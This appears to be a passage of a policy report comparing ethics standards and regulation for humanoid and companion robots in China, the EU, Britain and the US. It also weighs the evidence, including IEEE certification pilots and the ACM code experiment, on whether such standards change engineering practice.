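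The guidelines could gain some practical force through China's ethics reviews, which are compulsory for certain projects. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that researchers must submit their technical plans, data sources, risk assessments and contingency plans before starting. Reviewers must decide within 30 days and can ask for changes or reject the project. High-risk projects, including those that affect people's psychology and behaviour or involve highly automated decisions, also go to government-led expert review. A reviewer judging a companion robot will very likely consult the new guidelines, so a developer who ignores them could have trouble getting approval even without breaking any of their rules.

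### The proposal for a compulsory humanoid standard

Two days after the guidelines appeared, China's industry ministry announced a proposal for a compulsory national standard called *Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements*. Manufacturers do not have to comply with any of it yet. From 3 to 9 December 2026, the ministry is taking public comments on a plan to write the standard. If it goes ahead, drafting and consultation on a text would normally follow, and the contents could change or the project could fail.

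The ministry says humanoid robots are spreading quickly into homes, elder care, childcare and public services without uniform, binding ethics rules. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists the main provisions the ministry is considering. The table includes ways an inspector might check them.

| Subject | What the standard would require | How an inspector might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot while switched on | Watch it during a long conversation |
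| Emotional dependence | Limits on excessive emotional companionship; no encouragement of dependence | Simulate a lonely user for several weeks, though "excessive" still needs a definition |
| Emotional mode | One action turns it off | Turn it off and see whether the robot's behaviour changes |
| Intimate contact | The user has to confirm it actively | Try to obtain contact without confirming |
| Private situations | Protection starts automatically | Undress in front of a test camera, or use a dummy |
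| Personal data | Informed consent, encrypted biometric data, deletion within set periods, irreversible destruction when the robot is scrapped | Examine the software and try to recover data from a scrapped robot |
| Traceability | Each robot has a unique code that nobody can alter | Read the code and try to change it |

The unique code would make it possible to register robots, as the British research council's rules propose, but the ministry would still have to decide who keeps the register and who can consult it. The code would also help investigators match a log to the right robot when several identical ones work in the same building.

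Continuous identity reminders go further than Article 50, which may require telling someone only once. They would suit people with dementia, such as Edith, but may irritate other owners so much that they stop noticing the reminders, as people do with cookie notices. The ministry could reduce this problem by allowing a visible sign, such as a permanently lit panel, instead of repeated speech.

Restricting the standard to humanoids makes it easier to decide which products must comply, but it excludes other robots that cause some of the same problems. A robot seal or a talking bear, for example, can also encourage dependence. The science ministry's voluntary guidelines cover intelligent robots of any shape, so the binding standard would have a narrower scope.

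The proposal is part of a much larger programme. The ministry announced it alongside eight other proposed compulsory standards, including ones on humanoids' electrical and mechanical safety. In August, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported a draft plan to write at least 100 important standards for the industry by 2028. If China completes even part of this programme, manufacturers could have to meet ethical design requirements as well as electrical and mechanical ones before they can sell a humanoid.

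### Which route is likely to work better?

A compulsory standard is simpler for the public. A buyer in China would know that every new humanoid on sale had to have an off switch for its emotional mode. In the EU, a buyer would first have to find out whether the robot's AI was high-risk, which product law applied, and when that model first went on sale. Even then, the manufacturer might have followed a harmonised standard or used its own method.

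The European arrangement makes it easier for manufacturers to work around a bad standard. If a clause suits wheeled robots but makes no sense for legged ones, the manufacturer can meet the legal requirement in another way and explain why. Under a compulsory standard, the manufacturer would have to follow the clause until the government revised it or granted an exception. This flexibility matters for language-model robots because the technology changes quickly. A specific spoken warning may look outdated within two years, but the requirement that users understand what the robot is can stay the same.

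Both approaches have trouble with emotional attachment. China's ministry names the problem directly, but officials will have to define "excessive" companionship in terms an inspector can measure. The EU bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but the Commission didn't request standards on dependence. A European manufacturer that trains its robot to keep a lonely man talking might face no objection until someone could show serious harm. The Chinese proposal seems better here because it would require the manufacturer to act before the harm occurs.

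It isn't clear which route will be quicker. The EU needed more than three years to get from its first request to one cited standard, and most of the important standards are still missing. China has set an ambitious schedule for standards in general, but the ethics standard doesn't yet have an approved project or a date. Speed may also limit consultation, since a week is very little time for a disability organisation or a foreign manufacturer to learn of the proposal and comment on it. They should have another chance if a draft appears.

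### Britain and the United States

Britain has no general AI law for EN 18286 to support, so the British edition creates no presumption of conformity there. A British company needs it mainly to sell in the EU. For some product laws, including those on machinery safety, British ministers can "designate" standards to similar effect. BS 8611 is unlikely to be designated because it is a guide. It is more likely to have legal consequences through a purchase contract or as evidence in a negligence claim.

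The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act either. Federal agencies can make a standard binding by citing it in a regulation, and a 1995 law generally directs them to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own where practical. States can also reward companies for following a recognised document. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the AI risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, or with a similar recognised framework. A robot maker might argue that IEEE 7000 qualifies, since it includes a process for finding and controlling risks. IEEE 7001 would be harder to use for that defence because it leaves risk management to other documents.

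## Do ethics standards change what engineers and companies do?

Some companies and public bodies have used these standards on real systems, but there is little evidence that this changed the systems, and apparently none that it reduced harm. A standard can fail because engineers have not heard of it, know of it but do not use it, or apply it badly. It can also fail when a company follows it exactly, if its requirements are the wrong ones.

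### An experiment with the ACM code

The best experiment on developers' decisions tested a professional code instead of a technical standard. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then said how they would act in 11 dilemmas, such as whether to take data home on a personal drive to finish a job.

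Seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. The groups were also small. By a rough calculation, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect on a single dilemma only if the code changed the answers of at least 27 or so in every 100 professionals. It would probably have missed a code that changed one decision in ten, though such a code would be well worth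 having. Participants also stated their intentions in a questionnaire, without a manager pressing them to ship the product. That pressure might make people forget a code or give them a reason to cite one.

Later writers have sometimes claimed more than the experiment can support. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of industry, cites the experiment as arguing that the code had no impact on practitioners' work practices, but the experiment did not measure work practices. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) calls the results "disillusioning", and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses them, along with other studies, to argue that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with software developers, so these works agree partly because they rely on results from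 the same 168 people. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no effect.

News stories may influence behavior more than codes of ethics do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 who would. The researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. If the effect is real, putting a well-known accident beside each entry in a table of ethical hazards might make the table more influential with designers.

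The result also doesn't transfer easily to technical standards. A code has to persuade the person making the decision, but if a hospital's contract requires a robot to log its decisions, the engineer has to build the logger whether or not she agrees with the principle behind it.

### Do engineers know about the standards?

Before the study, only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students knew that ACM had a code of ethics, although it has had one since 1972. BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 are newer and more specialised, so probably fewer software developers have heard of them. Robot engineers might be more familiar with these standards, but there seems to be no survey of whether they are.

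Research on humanoid robots gives indirect evidence on this question. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most focused on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or ethical and social questions. Sárosi also found that key safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

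A count of papers doesn't measure what companies do, and a review of safety engineering will naturally include more work on falls than on deception. But engineers often take their methods from published research, and they will find far fewer tested techniques for keeping a humanoid from making people emotionally dependent than for keeping it from hitting them.

### What happened when people used them

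The most detailed published use of BS 8611 on a working robot comes from a European hospital. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023) assessed a machine that was about to start work in the radiology department. They began with an ethics canvas, a template for thinking through whom a technology affects and how. They found 49 ways the robot was likely to affect the main groups of people involved and 11 ways its failure or misuse was likely to affect the department's service, and proposed eight measures in response to reduce harm. They then carried out the BS 8611 risk assessment, identified nine risks they considered highly likely to occur, and proposed eight more measures.

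The standard doubled the number of measures after such a long search, which is encouraging, but any second method would probably have turned up something. If another team started with BS 8611, the canvas might seem to add the most. McGinn and colleagues found the two complementary because the canvas encouraged people to think critically from their own viewpoints and the standard gave a broader, more objective view. Alan Winfield was one of the authors, so this wasn't an independent test of the standard. The number of proposed measures also doesn't show whether patients or cleaners were better off.

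Most of the evidence on IEEE 7000 comes from the people who developed value-based engineering, the method built on the standard. Vienna may provide better evidence. In October 2024 the city announced that it would use the method to improve mein.wien, its online portal for residents. It also set a goal of at least one certification against the standard. An Austrian training company has used the method to assess new business software, and a European research project has used it on cultured meat. These cases show that people outside the original team are willing to use it. Vienna could show what the method changed by publishing the portal's requirements from before and after, with the reason for each difference.

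Published assessments of real products under IEEE 7001 are hard to find, even though the standard is free and almost any robot could reach its lowest level. The best-known examples are still two imaginary robots, a teddy bear and a hospital cleaner. Companies may be using the standard privately, or they may see no reason to use it because customers don't ask for it.

There is even less evidence on whether people apply the standards correctly. According to *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025), two existing standards list ethical hazards, one for robots and one for empathic systems, but neither explains how to find them in a particular product, so development teams often use "best guess" methods. Menon and colleagues propose a workshop with guide words instead, which they have now tried with 13 school pupils aged 13 to 17 as well as with adult researchers. It starts from plain-language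 descriptions and stories about the robot so that people without technical training can take part.

Even experts can leave out steps, as Winfield and Winkle did with RoboTED. A simple way to study correct use would be to give several teams the same robot and standard, then compare their lists of hazards and risk ratings. If one team rated addiction as a high risk and another rated it as low, a buyer would need to know who did the assessment before relying on it.

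### Certification by IEEE

IEEE runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, which has its own criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An organisation seeking certification first agrees with IEEE on what the assessment will cover. Assessors then rate the system's ethical risks to decide which criteria apply, and the organisation supplies evidence that it meets them. If the evidence is good enough, IEEE awards a certification mark.

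The first real-world test was on an email sorter. Wien Energie, an energy company owned by the city of Vienna, received more than 1,000 customer emails a day, and sorting them into about 15 categories took one person the entire working day. The new program took over the sorting, while staff still read and answered every email. In an article published by IEEE, Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the parent company, writes that five experts rated how likely the sorter was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity and trust. They considered it low-risk and chose only part of the accountability criteria. The company still had to provide evidence on 43 points, in a 150-page file.

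IEEE commented on each point and confirmed that the sorter deserved certification. Schabus praises the framework and mentions "many useful pointers to things that could be further improved", but doesn't name any change that the company made to the sorter. The sorter may not have needed any, since the most likely harm was that a complaint would reach the wrong team and get a late reply. The pilot shows that a large company can complete the process. A care robot would be a much better test of whether the process improves a product, but its file could be very long, since the email sorter's took 150 pages.

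In a later case, TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, based its assessment of an AI system for customs clearance on CertifAIEd. The assessment took about a year and ended in summer 2024, according to a press release on PresseBox.

The programme has trained many more people since then. In November 2024 IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, and by July 2026 its list had about 300 names. These figures count people who could assess a product, some of whom may never have done so. The number of certified products would be a better measure of whether companies want the service.

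In 2026 IEEE also offered a lighter option, in which a licensed assessor does a basic review and the company can list its product as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that this review does not meet the requirements for certification. The table gives the published prices for this option, IEEE's training, and full certification.

| Item | Who pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Professional training | The trainee or an employer | Typically €1,086; the certificate lasts three years |
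| Licence to carry out basic reviews | A new lead assessor | $999 a year |
| Listing a reviewed product | The product's company | $499 a year for each assessment |
| Upgrading a reviewed product to full certification | The product's company | $2,999 once, minus the listing fee |
| Full certification from the start | The product's company | Depends on size and scope |

### Why companies find the standards hard to use

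For a small robot maker, these fees are probably a minor part of the cost. Wiener Stadtwerke, the parent company in the Vienna pilot, has more than 15,000 employees and could spare people to collect meeting minutes, software details and strategy papers. In a company of ten, the engineer who writes the file may be the only one who can fix the robot. IEEE acknowledges that smaller firms may lack the ethics expertise of large ones, and that this widens the competitive gap between them. A demanding standard could therefore favour the companies that already dominate a market, even if smaller rivals make equally good robots.

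Assessors are also unevenly spread. IEEE lists four in mainland China and two in Japan, although both countries build many robots. An assessor who knows how to examine a recommendation program may not know how a robot's posture or voice affects a lonely person. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of what community groups think about robots meant to improve wellbeing, notes that commercial services audit AI without a body, but that such approaches are still limited for robots. Participants asked how they could know a wellbeing robot was safe, and wanted makers to test it on a wide range of people.

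Assessors sometimes have no test to use. The standardised assessment procedures that Agarwal and Nene list cover subjects such as classification accuracy, the robustness of neural networks, and fairness. None of them tests transparency, although IEEE 7001 is on their list of standards. *Who Owns The Robot?* points out that ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety, so an owner could become dependent on a robot that had passed every test under the standard.

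Companies also have to work out which documents to follow. The maker of a companion robot could reasonably consult BS 8611 and four IEEE standards or recommended practices, and might also need EN 18286 in the EU. Some of the work overlaps, but the terms and expected records differ from one document to the next.

Standards bodies have tried to reduce this problem by merging schemes. In 2024 IEEE and three European organisations combined CertifAIEd with a German specification and a French framework, citing the "fragmented landscape" of ways to assess AI. The result went to an IEEE working group, which approved a first draft of a standard, P8000.1, in April 2026. According to IEEE, the method can score a system separately on seven principles, including transparency and accountability, and is meant to support a rating service and certification. It could save companies work if it replaces the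 older schemes, but for now it adds to them, because IEEE still offers CertifAIEd.

The technology also changes faster than the standards. IEEE 7001 can stay unchanged for ten years, but a robot may run on another company's language model, which can change within a year. If an assessment takes as long as the one for the customs software, the supplier may replace the model before the robot is certified. Companies that expect this have a reason to delay certification, or to certify only the parts of the robot that seldom change.

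### Creating demand through buyers

IEEE 3119, the 2025 standard on procurement, gives government bodies that buy AI a process for defining the problem they want to solve, examining suppliers and their products, agreeing a contract and monitoring the system afterwards. The idea is that suppliers will take ethical questions more seriously if the answers affect whether they make a sale.

Suppose a city buying reception robots for its clinics asks each supplier how patients can challenge their place in the queue, who can read the robot's logs, and what happens when the supplier replaces the language model. A company that has already assessed its robot under IEEE 7001 can answer the question about logs at once. A competitor that hasn't must do that work or risk losing the order. The city can then put the answers into the contract and check them while the robot is in use. None of this requires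 changing individual engineers' attitudes, which the ACM code failed to do in the experiment.

The approach requires the buyer to have someone who can tell whether a supplier's answer is good or merely confident, and a small town may be as short of such people as a small company is. It doesn't directly cover families buying a companion robot, because they don't issue tenders, although they might benefit if a manufacturer sold them the same model it had improved for a city. It is too early to know whether the standard works. Researchers could get some early evidence by comparing the contracts an agency signed before and after adopting it, then checking whether suppliers kept their new promises.

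### Are the standards just good publicity?

Critics worry that companies will use ethics standards to look responsible without changing their products. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) warns that codes without practical guidance leave organisations vulnerable to "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism without substantive change. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* quotes an earlier report that describes many guidelines as a "trust us" form of corporate self-governance.

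IEEE's marketing gives the critics some support. IEEE tells companies that its mark will make their products stand out and reduce legal and reputational risk. It also claims that the lighter "assessed with" label "proves company dedication to ethical AI", though the label shows only that the company had its product assessed. After the Vienna pilot, IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna had become the first city in the world to earn the mark, but the pilot had assessed only one email sorter at a city-owned company. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought that experts had examined the city's use of AI in general.

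Defenders of certification can reply that there is nothing wrong with wanting good publicity. Few companies would pay for a mark that customers never saw, and a company with selfish motives may still improve its robot to get one. The mark's value depends on how hard it is to earn and whether outsiders can check it. In Vienna, five experts read evidence on 43 points, far more scrutiny than a company's own statement of values receives. If the sorter later lost customers' complaints, a journalist could ask to see what the company had claimed about error analysis and hold the company to it.

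This works only if outsiders can see the file. In a comment below Schabus's article on IEEE's website, a reader who was considering the framework asked to see the full Vienna report and to know what the 26 values and 43 criteria were. Critics who don't have these details can't check much.

The defence is more convincing when a company makes a specific claim that others can check against a public standard. If a manufacturer advertises level 3 for investigators under IEEE 7001, critics can ask for a sample log and compare it with the standard. They can't do this if the company shows only a logo, with no level or report. Buyers can ask for the full assessment and for a list of what the company changed because of it, since a company that only wanted the logo would struggle to produce that list.
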